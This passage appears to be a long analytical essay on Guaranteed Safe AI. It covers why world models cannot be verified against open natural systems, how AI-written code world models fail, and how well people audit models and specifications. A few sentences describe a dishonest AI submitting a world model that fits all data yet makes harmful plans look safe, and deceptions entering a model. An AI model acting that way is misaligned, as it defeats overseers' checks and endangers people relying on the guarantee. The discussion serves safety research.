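If proof can't establish that a model is adequate, the alternative is to compare the model with observations. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) examines how much such comparisons can establish. Its main examples are models of groundwater and rock chemistry, which governments wanted to use to show that buried nuclear waste would stay in place for a very long time.

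Oreskes and colleagues argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, because natural systems are open. In a closed system, such as pure mathematics, the definitions fix everything relevant. But a model of groundwater needs figures for how easily water passes through the rock at every point, and geologists have measurements from only a few places. Drilling everywhere wouldn't solve this, because closely spaced holes may change the flow that geologists are trying to measure.

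A good match with observations doesn't prove that a model is right. Suppose a woman says she will stay at home tomorrow if it rains. If you find her at home the next day, you can't conclude that it is raining, because she may have stayed in for another reason. In the same way, a true model would match the data, but a false one might too.

Philosophers call this underdetermination: the data don't determine which model is true. To see how it affects a safety proof, suppose that the factory logs the tank for 1,000 steps and the gain never exceeds 2 degrees. All of these models fit the log perfectly:

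- The gain never exceeds 2.
- The gain never exceeds 2 unless the air outside is above 35 degrees, when it reaches 4. The air stayed cooler than that while the log was running.
- The gain never exceeds 2 until the insulation is ten years old, when it rises to 4.

The controller is safe in the first model and unsafe in the other two. More data would rule out some of the rivals, but others would still fit. To choose among them, an engineer has to use something besides the log, such as knowledge of how insulation ages or a preference for simple explanations. These are often very good guides, but a small program could not apply them to every model and return a yes or no.

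Two mistakes can also cancel out. Suppose the tank gains 4 degrees a step and the cooler removes 5, but the model puts these at 2 and 3. While the cooler runs, the temperature falls by 1 degree a step, as the model predicts. Engineers who took all their readings with the cooler on would see a perfect match. When the controller then takes over and switches the cooler off at 44, the tank rises to 48 in one step, while the model predicts 46. The readings were accurate, but they didn't cover the way the controller runs the tank.

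Hydrologists have gone back to check the predictions of groundwater models that had matched past data. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five such checks, in which no model had predicted the future accurately. Usually the modellers had misunderstood the system or hadn't foreseen a change in it, such as a change in climate. Five checks is a small sample, and groundwater is unusually hard to observe, so these results are weak evidence about models of aircraft or tanks. But they do show that competent modellers can compare a model with data and still make inaccurate predictions with it.

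Because of this, Oreskes and colleagues objected to the word "validation" and preferred "confirmation", which comes in degrees. *Ground-water models* (1993) likewise warned that the public takes "validated" to mean that a model is correct.

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, thinks that even "confirming the model" is the wrong goal. Scientists usually know from the start that some of their model's assumptions are false, so there is little point in collecting evidence that the model is true. They can instead test whether it is adequate for a purpose, which it can be even if it is wrong about a great deal. Parker's example is a model of the rise in sea level near a hurricane. It is adequate if forecasters who use it in their usual way, in a climate like today's, will very probably be right about whether the water passes certain danger levels in the next 48 hours.

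Adequacy for a purpose is a much more reasonable standard than truth, and it is what the adequacy claim needs. The tank's model only has to be right that the gain stays at or below 2 degrees and that the cooler removes 3. It doesn't have to predict each temperature. But on Parker's account, success at one purpose may be little evidence of success at another, and changing the users, the method or the circumstances can make an adequate model inadequate. So the standard is easier to meet, but a program still couldn't certify that a model meets it.

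Underdetermination also makes it risky to accept a world model from an untrusted AI. With a proof checker, it doesn't matter who wrote a proof, but it matters a lot who wrote a world model if people check it only against the data. Many models fit the data, and some of them will make a harmful plan look harmless. A dishonest AI could submit one of those without falsifying any measurements, and the model would pass every comparison with the data.

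### Has the problem only been moved?

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI make much the same complaint as Smith. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers one of them, Andrew Dickson. His first objection is that proofs are about symbols, so the guarantees will concern only simplified and uncertain representations of the world. His example is the Perseverance lander on Mars. Its engineers had a formal guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but they had no such guarantee about the landing, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software from working.

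Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing software, and describes verification as an important part of a portfolio. But in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says of the plan to prove an AI safe relative to a world model that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather people spent the time listing the dangers and asking directly why each would or wouldn't happen.

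Dalrymple and colleagues reply that this objection applies to any strategy for making AI safe, because every such strategy relies on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong. They say a world model makes those beliefs explicit.

Replacing a problem with an easier one is progress. Before the proof, the factory's engineers had to establish whether the controller would keep the tank below 47 degrees from every permitted starting temperature and through every possible sequence of heat gains. Now they have to check whether the gain stays at or below 2 degrees, whether the cooler removes 3, and whether the thermometer is accurate. They can measure all three, leave a margin for error, and fit an alarm that goes off if the gain reaches 2.5. The measurements will also be useful for the next controller. If they had only tested the controller, they would be relying on the assumption that the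 future will resemble the tests, which is much harder to measure or monitor.

But a model makes explicit only the assumptions that somebody put into it. Every safety proof also assumes that nothing left out of the model matters, and the model does not record what was left out. The designers at Thule never wrote down the assumption that the moon does not reflect radar. If they had, someone would surely have noticed the mistake. Making assumptions explicit therefore helps a great deal in catching wrong numbers, but much less in catching omissions.

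*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* claims only that this approach doesn't obviously need more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than others. That doesn't show that a world model's assumptions are as likely to be true as those of other approaches. The paper's claim seems right for a model of a tank, but it is harder to believe for a model of how millions of people will react to an AI's advice.

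Dalrymple and colleagues also make a more ambitious argument. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans very reliably. An AI could hardly do this unless the world were predictable enough to plan in, so if AI can be that dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

This argument doesn't quite work, because proving safety requires a broader model than planning does. An AI can succeed with a model of the few things its plan depends on, and correct its course when something unexpected happens. A safety proof needs a model of everything the plan might damage, including things that don't matter for the AI's goals. The argument shows at most that accurate models of some things exist, and even those may be buried in a neural network, where a verifier can't use them.

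They add that if nobody can make a model accurate enough to ensure that an AI meets some specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it in any other way. That is probably true if "ensure" means something close to proof. But people often have good reason to rely on things they can't model. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, relying on evidence from patients who had taken it. The case for a model is strongest when an AI's first serious mistake might be irreversible, because observing the AI in use is then a poor way to learn about it. This is a reason to try to build a model, but it doesn't show that any particular model is adequate.

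### Models derived from physics

The most promising way around the problem is to derive the model from the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that today's best theories seem completely accurate within certain domains. Physicists do not yet understand quantum gravity, for example, but it appears to make no difference to today's AI systems. One could be confident in the result if someone proved that a simple model allows everything the laws of physics allow, and if the specification kept the system within the domain where those laws are reliable.

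This would be an improvement. A checker could verify the proof that the model is a sound simplification of the physics, because that proof relates two formal objects. It could not verify that the physics is right, but physicists have tested that far more thoroughly than anyone will ever test a factory.

But the laws of physics don't imply that a tank gains at most 2 degrees a step. They allow a fire in the next room, which could heat the tank faster. To get the limit of 2 degrees, the modeller has to add facts about this tank, such as how thick the insulation is, whether it is dry, and what stands nearby. Somebody has to inspect the tank to learn these facts. Without them, the model would have to allow for the fire, and in that model the controller isn't safe. Ladkin's oranges are similar. The count of five may be exactly right, but somebody had to look in the bowl to get it, and it will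 be wrong if somebody eats one tomorrow.

### Specifications that hold in every world

Another option is to do without a world model and prove that a specification holds in every possible world. Some specifications do. The tank's controller orders cooling whenever its input is 45 or above, and this follows from its code alone. (Fetzer would add that it follows only for the algorithm, since a real controller can lose power.)

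In *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) gives the extreme case of a specification that is logically equivalent to "true". A one-step proof shows that any program meets it. Ladkin offered this as a refutation of Fetzer's claim that verifying a real program is impossible, and the logic is sound. But the specification doesn't restrict what the program does, so knowing that a program meets it is useless.

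"The tank stays below 47 degrees" does not hold in every world, because in some worlds the gain reaches 4. Adding a condition fixes this. The claim becomes "if the gain is at most 2, the cooler removes 3 and the thermometer is right, the tank stays below 47", which is true in every world, and a checker can confirm it. It is true even of the tank with wet insulation that has just passed 50 degrees, because that tank doesn't meet the condition. The adequacy claim is now that the factory's own tank meets the condition, and the factory still has to find out whether it does.

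### Whether mathematics has the same gap

A defender of world models might argue that engineers can perhaps accept a gap between a formal model and the world, because mathematicians also have to compare something formal with something informal. Lean can't check whether a line of code states the theorem Fermat had in mind. Barwise went further and argued that formal proofs are themselves only a mathematical model of the proofs mathematicians actually give. Logicians needed several attempts to get the rules of formal proof right, and some published versions allowed "proofs" that were not valid reasoning.

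The comparison is fair as far as it goes, and the gap has caused real errors. But the gap is between a statement and what people mean by it, so they can close it by reading and thinking, without measuring anything. They can try the definition on small cases, or write a second definition independently and have Lean prove that the two are equivalent. Smith gave the underlying reason. Mathematics is about abstract structures, so its models and its subject matter are much the same kind of thing. A correct definition of a prime number also stays correct, whereas a correct model of a tank can become wrong overnight if the tank's heat gain changes.

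A safety specification, like a formal mathematical statement, can fail to express what people need. For example, they might write "below 47 degrees" when they needed "below 40". A world model can have the same problem, and it can also misdescribe the physical system. If two teams independently wrote models of the tank and used Lean to prove them equivalent, the proof would show that the teams agreed, but both might have wrongly assumed that the insulation was dry.

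### Putting a number on the doubt

Proponents account for the chance that the model is wrong. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, (1 − ε)ⁿ, the guarantee weakens as the model's chance of error per step (ε) or the number of steps (n) increases.

Suppose ε is 0.001, so that the model has a 99.9% chance of being right at any given step. Over 1,000 steps the formula gives

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A flawless proof about a model that is right 99.9% of the time therefore guarantees only a 37% chance of safety over 1,000 steps.

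Even the 37% depends on how the errors are spread out. The formula holds only if the chance of an error at each step, given no errors so far, is at most ε. If ε is only the average chance per step, the chance of an error-free run could be almost anything. For example, if every run of 1,000 steps contains exactly one error, at a random point, the chance of an error at any particular step is 0.001, but no run is error-free. If instead one factory in a thousand has wet insulation, and the model is wrong at every step there and right at every step in the others, the chance at any particular step is again 0.001, but 99.9% of runs have no errors. Omissions like the moon at Thule tend to produce errors in clusters, and someone who hasn't thought of the omission can't know how the errors will be clustered.

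The proof can't supply ε, so engineers usually estimate it from observation. If the model were wrong once in 1,000 steps on average, and errors were independent, it would complete 3,000 steps without an error only about 5% of the time. So after watching 3,000 error-free steps, an engineer could say with 95% confidence that ε is no more than 0.001. That is enough for the 37% figure. Raising the guarantee to 99% over 1,000 steps would require an ε of about one in 100,000, and therefore about 300,000 error-free steps.

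This is ordinary statistical testing, which assumes that future steps will resemble those already observed. That weakness led proponents to look for an alternative to testing. Testing the model is still better than testing only the controller, because one set of observations can support proofs about many controllers.

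## What mistakes do AI-written world models contain, and which checks catch them?

If AI writes most of the world model, the guarantee depends on what kinds of mistakes AI makes. In 2026 researchers asked language models to write programs that model board games, everyday situations and living tissue. Most of the programs ran without trouble, but many described something different from what the researchers had asked for.

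### How a language model writes a world model

A code world model is a world model in the form of an executable program, often one that a language model has written. For the factory tank, the core could be a single function:

```
def next_temperature(temp, cooler_on, gain):
    return temp + gain - (3 if cooler_on else 0)
```

A planner can call this function thousands of times to find out where different choices lead, without touching the real tank.

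Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, used a typical method to get such programs for board games:

1. The language model receives the rules in English, along with sample games between players who move at random.
2. It writes a Python program with functions for the starting position, the legal moves, the position after a move, whether the game is over, and who won.
3. A test program replays the sample games and compares each predicted position with the real one.
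4. Where they differ, the test program sends back an error message and the language model writes a corrected version.
5. This continues until the program gets every sampled move right, or until it has used up five rounds of corrections.

A search program then uses the finished model to look ahead and choose moves. At Connect Four, this combination won 29 of 30 games against the same language model choosing its moves directly.

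Other systems start without the rules. WorldCoder (2024), an early example, acted in an unfamiliar environment, wrote a Python program to explain what had happened, and revised the program when a new observation contradicted it. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) applied the same idea to puzzle games that come with no instructions. Its agent also had to keep simplifying its program, because many programs fit a short history and a simple one is more likely to predict later observations correctly. The agent solved 8 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.4 and 15 with GPT-5.5.

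A language model could also predict each next state itself, without writing a program, but small errors then accumulate. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on three small simulated worlds, one of them a software team's backlog of work and bugs. The programs were exactly right in all 24 runs of 20 steps, while the language model made at least one error in every run.

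If a program contains a wrong rule, it will apply that rule every time. Schwoebel and colleagues call a program "verified" once it runs in a sandbox without breaking declared conditions, such as a count never going below zero. A second language model can also review the program. They say that passing these checks doesn't establish that the rules are right. When a small, weak language model wrote the programs, the checks accepted every one, although none handled all of its cases correctly. The meaning of "verified" therefore depends on what was checked. For the seL4 kernel, it meant a proof that the code does everything its specification requires.

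### Programs that run but describe something else

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) examined whether a world model that runs properly is also faithful. They wrote 44 scenarios, ten of which only test the scoring method. From the other 34, they collected 410 world models written by five language models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Llama 3.3, Qwen 3.8 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each world model lists the people and machines involved, what each can do and observe, and what can happen next, with probabilities.

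A mechanical audit then checked that each model ran and was consistent, for example that its probabilities added up to one.

| Scenarios | Models written | Passed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Games with known rules | 135 | 134 |
| Open-ended situations, such as dividing scarce resources | 135 | 104 |
| Situations in which local customs matter | 140 | 125 |

For each game, the researchers had written a reference model by hand, so they could also check whether the AI's version had the right structure. They ignored differences in naming and order, and compared the first three steps of play. The score combines two fractions. Coverage is how much of the reference the AI's model reproduces, and precision is how much of the AI's model the reference justifies. The combined score, called F1, is

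F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision),

which is 1 for a perfect match and low if either fraction is low. Of the 134 game models that passed the audit, only 28 matched the reference exactly. The mean score was 0.366, and half of the models scored below 0.18.

In the games, the language models' mistakes were mostly additions. Claude Opus 5 was the most extreme. All 27 of its game models passed the audit, but their average precision was 0.14. The scenario for one game explicitly allows only two bid levels, but one of Claude's models of it had four and grew to 101 states. A planner using that model would spend its time on strategies that don't exist in the real game.

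In the open-ended situations, four of the five language models mostly left things out. Their precision was 0.77 to 0.86, but their coverage was only 0.21 to 0.38. Claude again included more, with coverage of 0.72 and precision of 0.45. The language models also differed on basic features of the same situations. Ten of Claude's 11 world models involved chance, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.

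For a safety proof, omissions are usually more dangerous than inventions. The verifier may accept a bad plan if the model leaves out a disaster that can happen, while an invented disaster may make it reject a good plan. But some inventions might also lead it to accept a bad plan, such as a supervisor who always steps in at the last moment, when the real building has no such person.

Djaffal and colleagues also tested whether naming a country changed the models. In one scenario, a robot that supports a human resources department receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence attached. When the label was "Crowded India", Llama's model had eight states, and the robot could go from analysing the evidence to taking action in two steps. With "USA (Native American)", the same complaint had to go through a chain of 16 states. None of the models contained a stereotyped word. Naming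 the country changed the average score on an automatic checklist of expected content by at most 0.019, so someone relying on the checklist would have missed the difference.

It is too early to call this bias. Human reviewers have not yet judged which differences the scenarios justify, and the researchers generated only one world model for each combination. A language model often gives different answers to the same request, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

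The low scores in the games also do not show that four out of five AI-written models of simple games are bad. Djaffal and colleagues point out that a situation may have several reasonable formalizations, which they think is the most likely explanation when all five language models depart from the reference on the same game. Their scoring also penalises extra detail. One of their hand-written test models scored 0.68, although it left out almost nothing and only split events more finely than the reference did. They also switched off the language models' reasoning for the games. The forbidden bids are a plain mistake, however, and the automatic checklist passed all 135 game models, including the one with this mistake.

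Having several reasonable formalizations is also a problem for a guarantee, because a controller may be safe in one and unsafe in another, as with the rival models of the tank. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (2026) describes the same difficulty in science, where a verbal description leaves choices open and different choices give simulations that are physically valid but scientifically distinct.

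### One missing rule

Djaffal and colleagues didn't measure whether the mistakes they found would lead a planner to act badly. Aguilar Martín did, with a chess-like game on a board of 25 squares. Each side tries to capture the other's general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the side with more pieces wins. A program written from the old rules goes wrong in one place, which in simplified form looks like this:

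```
if moves == 100:
    return "draw"    # in the true game, the side with more pieces wins
```

Random players usually lose a general long before move 100, so the new rule decided only 2.5% of random games. It decided about half of the games between competent players, which in this study were copies of the search program. A model without the rule could therefore correctly predict every move in a sample of random games. The model was also right about at least 98% of the positions that the search program considered when using it.

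To measure how much the missing rule affected play, Aguilar Martín wrote a stand-in by hand that lacked the rule but was otherwise correct. A player using this stand-in scored 0.404 per game against a player with the true rules, counting a draw as half a win. When both players had the true rules, the score was 0.495, so the missing rule lowered the score by 0.091 per game. The comparison used 4,800 games, and the 95% interval for the reduction is 0.065 to 0.117.

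AI-written models did worse than the stand-in. Aguilar Martín gave a language model the incomplete rules 20 times, and nine of the resulting programs passed the test with 100% accuracy. Those nine scored 0.345, probably because they had other small flaws. In all nine cases, the sample happened not to include a game that the missing rule decided, and no program passed when the sample did include one.

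The 98% accuracy figure hides the problem because it averages a few decisive positions with many unimportant ones. The search program also compounds the problem by acting on the error. A losing player who wrongly expects a draw at move 100 will stall until then.

Aguilar Martín picked this rule because it is rare in random play and common in skilled play. Such rules were hard to find. In Connect Four, every rule that made a big difference to skilled play also decided at least 12% of random games, so a modest sample would reveal it. Random testing works well when it reaches the same situations as real use. In small games with complete rules, programs that passed the test were also right, or very nearly right, about the positions that came up in skilled play. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that mattered.

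### How many test runs it takes

How much harm a missing rule does depends on how likely the tests are to reveal it. Let r be the rule's rarity, meaning the chance that one random run triggers it. The chance that a run doesn't trigger it is 1 − r. If the runs are independent, the chance that none of N runs triggers it is (1 − r)ᴺ. A model that lacks the rule passes only in that case, and if it passes, it causes an average loss that we can call the cost. So

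expected harm = cost × (1 − r)ᴺ.

With the cost of 0.091 from the board game, this gives:

| Rarity of the rule | 20 test runs | 200 test runs | 5,000 test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.055 | 0.0006 | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.089 | 0.074 | 0.0006 |

Testing with 200 runs removes about 99% of the harm for the more common rule, but less than a fifth for a rule that is 25 times rarer. Testers need about 25 times as many runs to remove about 99% of the harm for the rarer rule.

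The formula gives the expected loss before anyone runs the tests. Once a model that lacks the rule has passed, the expected loss is the full 0.091, whether it passed 20 runs or 5,000.

Testers can't simply use the formula to decide when to stop, because they would need to know how rarely a rule applies, and how much harm missing it does, before they know the rule exists. In this game, the harm was also limited to a fraction of a win. A power grid could have a rare failure that does thousands of times as much harm as a common one, and the expected harm rises in proportion. The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that the problem is over once a test reveals the missing rule.

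### Showing the AI what it missed

In Aguilar Martín's experiments, the language models usually couldn't fix the problem even after the tests had revealed it. They received 54 real examples of the missing rule and up to 12 rounds of corrections, but accuracy stayed at 0.959 and none of the programs included the rule. With 120 artificial examples, from positions that can't occur in a real game, the larger model's accuracy fell to 0.004 because it broke parts of the program that had been correct.

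Aguilar Martín then found that the error messages had been cut off before the expected result, which could have explained the failures. In 12 more runs with repaired messages, again no program implemented the rule, though in nine of them the language model fixed everything else. When the English instructions included the rule, the language model implemented it correctly on the first try. Aguilar Martín concluded that these models translate rules into code but don't infer missing ones.

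That conclusion may be too strong. Under the instructions given to the language models, move 100 brings a draw, but the examples they were given contradicted this. One Claude model noticed the conflict and decided that its program "already matched the specification". Many human programmers would do the same. Some of the failure may therefore come from trusting an incomplete specification over the data, which is still a serious problem for a world model but is different from being unable to infer a rule.

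Newer agents also do much better when they are given no rules and can experiment. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 25 public puzzle games in fewer than half as many actions as the human baseline. The games were public before the model came out, so it may have learned something about them in training, and Rodionov had not tested it on unseen games. Even so, AI can probably do more than translate rules somebody has given it.

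At the highest effort setting, the agent also completed every game when it kept only written notes and no executable model. Winning is therefore poor evidence that an agent has written down a complete model of the game. When a program was required, the agent could check it by replaying recorded moves, but as Rodionov notes, this covers only situations that have already come up. To learn an unstated rule, the agent generally has to trigger it or see something closely related. In a game, it can risk losing a level to find such a rule because it can try again, but a grid operator can't deliberately black out a city to learn what causes blackouts.

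### Sending an expert instead

Because the trouble came from where the tests were done, Aguilar Martín tried testing in the right places. The test used Beacon, a game built by hand for the purpose, and a model of it with a deliberate error.

In the game Beacon, each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1. Players take turns, and each must make eight safe moves to survive. The safe move depends on the player's own type, so a competent player always survives, while a random one has an even chance of losing at every turn. Two random players both reach the end in only one game out of 65,536. In the final round, each player guesses the other's type, which a competent player can work out from the moves. Aguilar Martín changed a correct model so that it got the other player's type backwards, but only in the final round.

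This model had no mismatches in 8,156 checks across 2,000 random test games. A player using it then lost all 1,200 games against a player with the correct model. The test was weak because, according to the formula, 2,000 random games have a 97% chance of never reaching the final round.

When Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game by the expert search program, the test found four mismatches and rejected the model. That one game was more useful for testing the model than the 1,999 random ones. Test engineers similarly ask experienced operators which situations worry them.

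The expert in this experiment had the true rules, though. If it had planned with the faulty model, it might have avoided the positions where the model was wrong. Which errors a run catches also depends on the choice of expert, and this one would have missed any in positions it never reaches. Aguilar Martín also found the error without an expert, by searching the true game from the deepest positions first. The search needed only 17 positions because Beacon hardly branches. In most games the number of positions grows exponentially, and the search cannot prove a model correct unless it covers them all.

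### Checks that need no right answer

Both studies could compare the AI's model with a correct, or at least trusted, one. Djaffal and colleagues had their hand-written reference models. Aguilar Martín had the true game as a program, which labelled the sample moves, refereed the matches and guided the expert. Nobody has a program like that for a power grid, and anyone who did would use it as the world model.

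Without a reference, people can still run mechanical checks and compare the model with data. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied how much these checks catch when language models write probabilistic programs, the form Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for AI-written world models. When the language models worked from neutral descriptions, between 15% and 47% of the programs that ran had the wrong statistical assumptions. Ordinary software tests, which check that a program runs and returns the right kind of output, caught none of these errors.

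Comparing the programs with data worked much better. Suppose a program models the number of patients who arrive at a hospital each day with a Poisson distribution, which forces the variance to equal the mean. If the mean is 10, the standard deviation has to be about 3. Suppose the real daily numbers have a standard deviation of 8. We can fit the program to the data, use it to generate thousands of artificial datasets, and measure how much each one varies. Almost none will vary as much as the real one, so the program must be underestimating the spread and would predict far too few crowded days.

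Xu and colleagues planted 14 kinds of error in working programs to measure how many of the errors such checks would catch. Without a correct program for comparison, the checks caught 62% of the errors. This rose to 78% when the checker could also fit a few standard models and test whether any predicted better than the program. The checks wrongly flagged only 2% of correct programs.

These are good results for checks that don't need the right answer, but they leave at least a fifth of the errors undetected. The hardest error to catch was a wrong formula for turning inputs into a prediction, because it often fit the data fairly well. Even with a correct program for comparison, the checks caught it only 26% of the time. All of these checks also cover only situations that appear in the data.

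A weak check can be worse than none. Xu and colleagues asked language models to repair faulty programs. When told only that the program might be wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 75% of the errors that nobody could spot from the code alone. It fixed only 25% when it was also told that the program had passed its tests, and all of them when it was given the results of comparing the program with data. Each figure comes from only a few runs, but the pattern held when the researchers pooled all the models. People reviewing a world model might easily miss errors in the same way if it came with a list of passed tests.

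No single set of checks works in every domain, either. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, survey methods for generating simulated environments. They find that every way of checking the environments is specific to one domain, and conclude that no transferable standard exists for what counts as a correct environment. For example, one system uses database queries and another uses tests of individual functions. Lean, by contrast, uses the same kernel to check proofs in number theory and quantum computing.

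### Does AI help with models as much as with proofs?

Andrew Dickson, the critic who used the Mars lander as an example, argued in 2024 that there was good evidence that AI would make theorem proving easier, but much less evidence that it would help with modelling and specification, where he saw the greatest difficulties. He doubted that human-level AI would change much, because human experts had already spent millions of hours on models of physics and biology. He expected major help only with superintelligence, if at all.

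He was right about proofs. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. But his prediction about models now looks too pessimistic, at least about writing them.

The best evidence comes from biology. In *MorpheusAI*, Chandratre, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 15 published studies of how cells move, grow and organise themselves, and had them build a working simulation of each without human help. Ten of the studies described a computer model, which the agents had to rebuild in different software. The other five reported only experiments, so the agents had to come up with the mechanism. The researchers scored the results on criteria the agents never saw, such as whether a pattern had the right number of stripes.

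Agents using GPT-6.1 Sol met between 83% and 86% of the criteria, weighted by importance, when they could run their simulations and look at the results, but 55% when they could only write the model. They did almost as well on studies without a published model as on those with one. Each simulation took under two hours on average and cost about four dollars. For a study of how human embryos implant in the womb, an agent turned the reported interactions between molecules into rules for when cells stick together and change type. In its simulation, the embryo crossed the surface of the womb lining after about eight days, as in the experiment.

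Chandratre and colleagues describe this kind of modelling as slow, specialist work, so AI that does it for a few dollars saves modellers a lot of effort. This counts against Dickson's prediction that AI would be of little help before superintelligence, even if he had in mind something much harder than simulating a small patch of tissue, such as predicting whether a new DNA sequence would harm a human body.

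The models may still be inadequate for a safety proof. Each study had only three to ten criteria, and they mostly tested whether the simulation reproduced what the biologists had seen. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) warns that a simulation can produce a phenomenon in many ways, some of which may have no connection to its real causes. An embryo model might get the timing right with the wrong chemistry, and then wrongly predict the effect of a drug that blocks one of the molecules. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) tested more directly whether AI agents can work out mechanisms from real data. It used examples from 14 scientific fields and found substantial room for improvement.

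Dickson's comparison between proofs and models therefore still holds, but for a different reason from the one he gave. AI has become good at producing both. If an AI writes a thousand attempted proofs and one is correct, a proof checker will find it. If it writes a thousand tissue models that all fit the published data, no program can pick out the right one. Biologists have to find an experiment for which the models predict different results and run it in the laboratory. AI can help them choose the experiment, but the cells will still take just as long to grow.

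## Can people audit an AI-written world model by reading it?

No program can pick the adequate model out of a thousand that fit the data, so proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI want people to read the model. An AI would draft it in a modelling language that experts understand, and the experts would inspect, correct and approve it before anyone relies on a proof about it. They can use knowledge that isn't in the data, for example that wet insulation lets in more heat.

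Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a narrow AI system that would work much like a programming assistant, suggesting parts of the world model, proposing edits and generating cases that might surprise the expert. Ammann rejects full automation because an AI's mistakes or deliberate deceptions would then enter the world model, the one part of the argument that no proof covers.

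Reading the world model will matter more as AI takes over the proving, because people will then mostly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, as Ammann expects in the UK programme's 2026 thesis. A mistake in these also does more damage when many proofs depend on it. One wrong heat gain in a shared model of the factory tank would undermine the safety proof of every controller that relied on it.

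### What the auditor would get

Ammann wants tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and let them look up where a choice came from. For the tank, a tool might show that the proof relies on an unwritten assumption that the cooler starts within one step. It might raise the heat gain from 2 degrees to 4 and show the temperature going from 44 to 48. The record for the 2-degree limit might show that an AI took it from a test of dry insulation and that an engineer approved it in March. An auditor who read that record would know to ask whether the limit still holds when rain wets the insulation.

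*EconCSLib* (2026), a project that translates economics papers into Lean, already has a simple version of such a record. Its dashboard shows each statement from a paper next to the Lean version and an AI's translation of the Lean back into ordinary mathematics. The AI writes this translation without seeing the paper. If it differs from the paper's statement, one of the translations may be wrong. The project's files store the reviewer's verdict with a name, a time and a hash of the Lean statement. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the statement's text, so later readers can tell whether the statement has changed since the review. Even with these aids, mismatches between paper and Lean are the most common problem the developers have found.

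### Tracing a hazard to an assumption

In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Zou, Stefanakos and colleagues at the University of York (2026) propose a format meant for this kind of audit. It combines a description of what causes what with probabilities and strict constraints, which together define the conditions in which a system can operate safely. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains why prediction isn't enough. A model may learn that collisions are more common when visibility is poor, but a safety engineer needs to know what happens to the car if visibility or its sensors get worse.

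Here is a much simplified example of what an auditor might see, with invented numbers:

| Quantity | Depends on | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which the car sees an obstacle | Fog, sensors | At least 50 metres |
| Reaction time | Software | 0.5 seconds |
| Braking | Road surface | 8 metres per second, each second |
| Stopping distance | Speed, reaction time, braking | Calculated |
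| Collision | Stopping distance, seeing distance | Happens if the car needs more room than it has |

At 20 metres per second, the car travels 10 metres before it reacts and 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres while it brakes. It stops in 35 metres, so no collision occurs in the model.

The auditor traces the hazard backwards from the collision. At this speed, the car needs more than 50 metres to stop if its braking falls below 5. The auditor looks up the figure of 8 and finds that somebody measured it on a dry road. On a wet road it might be 4, and the car would need 60 metres. Whether the car collides therefore depends on an unstated assumption about the weather, and the engineers can require the car to stay below about 18 metres per second in the wet.

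A causal diagram also makes some omissions visible. If nothing connects fog with wet roads, the model treats them as independent. Suppose 2% of trips are foggy and 10% are on wet roads. The model then implies that 0.2% of trips have both. If the road is wet on half of the foggy trips, the true figure is 1%, five times as high. An auditor can find this mistake by checking whether each unconnected pair of quantities should be connected.

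This doesn't work for a quantity that isn't in the diagram. If nobody thought of low sun blinding the camera, the auditor has no entry to question. Better probabilities won't help either. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) notes that calibration can't recover a hazard that the model has no way to represent.

The number of pairs also grows quickly. A model with 100 quantities has 4,950 pairs, which would take 165 hours to check at two minutes each. With 1,000 quantities there are 499,500 pairs, or about eight years of full-time work. Engineers can divide a large model into parts and audit them separately, but fog and wet roads might end up in different parts, and the audits would then miss that pair. They could also ask an AI which pairs deserve attention, but then they would be relying on the AI to locate the mistakes.

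### How well people review specifications

The closest experiments to such an audit asked people to check formal specifications. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people sets of formal rules for an agent playing capture the flag on a grid. Participants judged whether the rules would keep the agent out of harm and let it complete its task, and they were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve the rules they saw, so they were more accurate when the rules were valid.

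In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency with AI-written specifications. They gave 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion (a line of code stating what must be true of the function's result). The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both cases, and experience made no measurable difference.

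The hardest example was a function that finds the items two lists have in common and returns each once. The incorrect assertion kept repeated items from the first list, so it would reject a correct answer whenever that list contained a shared item twice. Only 10% of the programmers who saw the assertion noticed the error. A majority vote among five such programmers would have approved the assertion about 99 times in 100.

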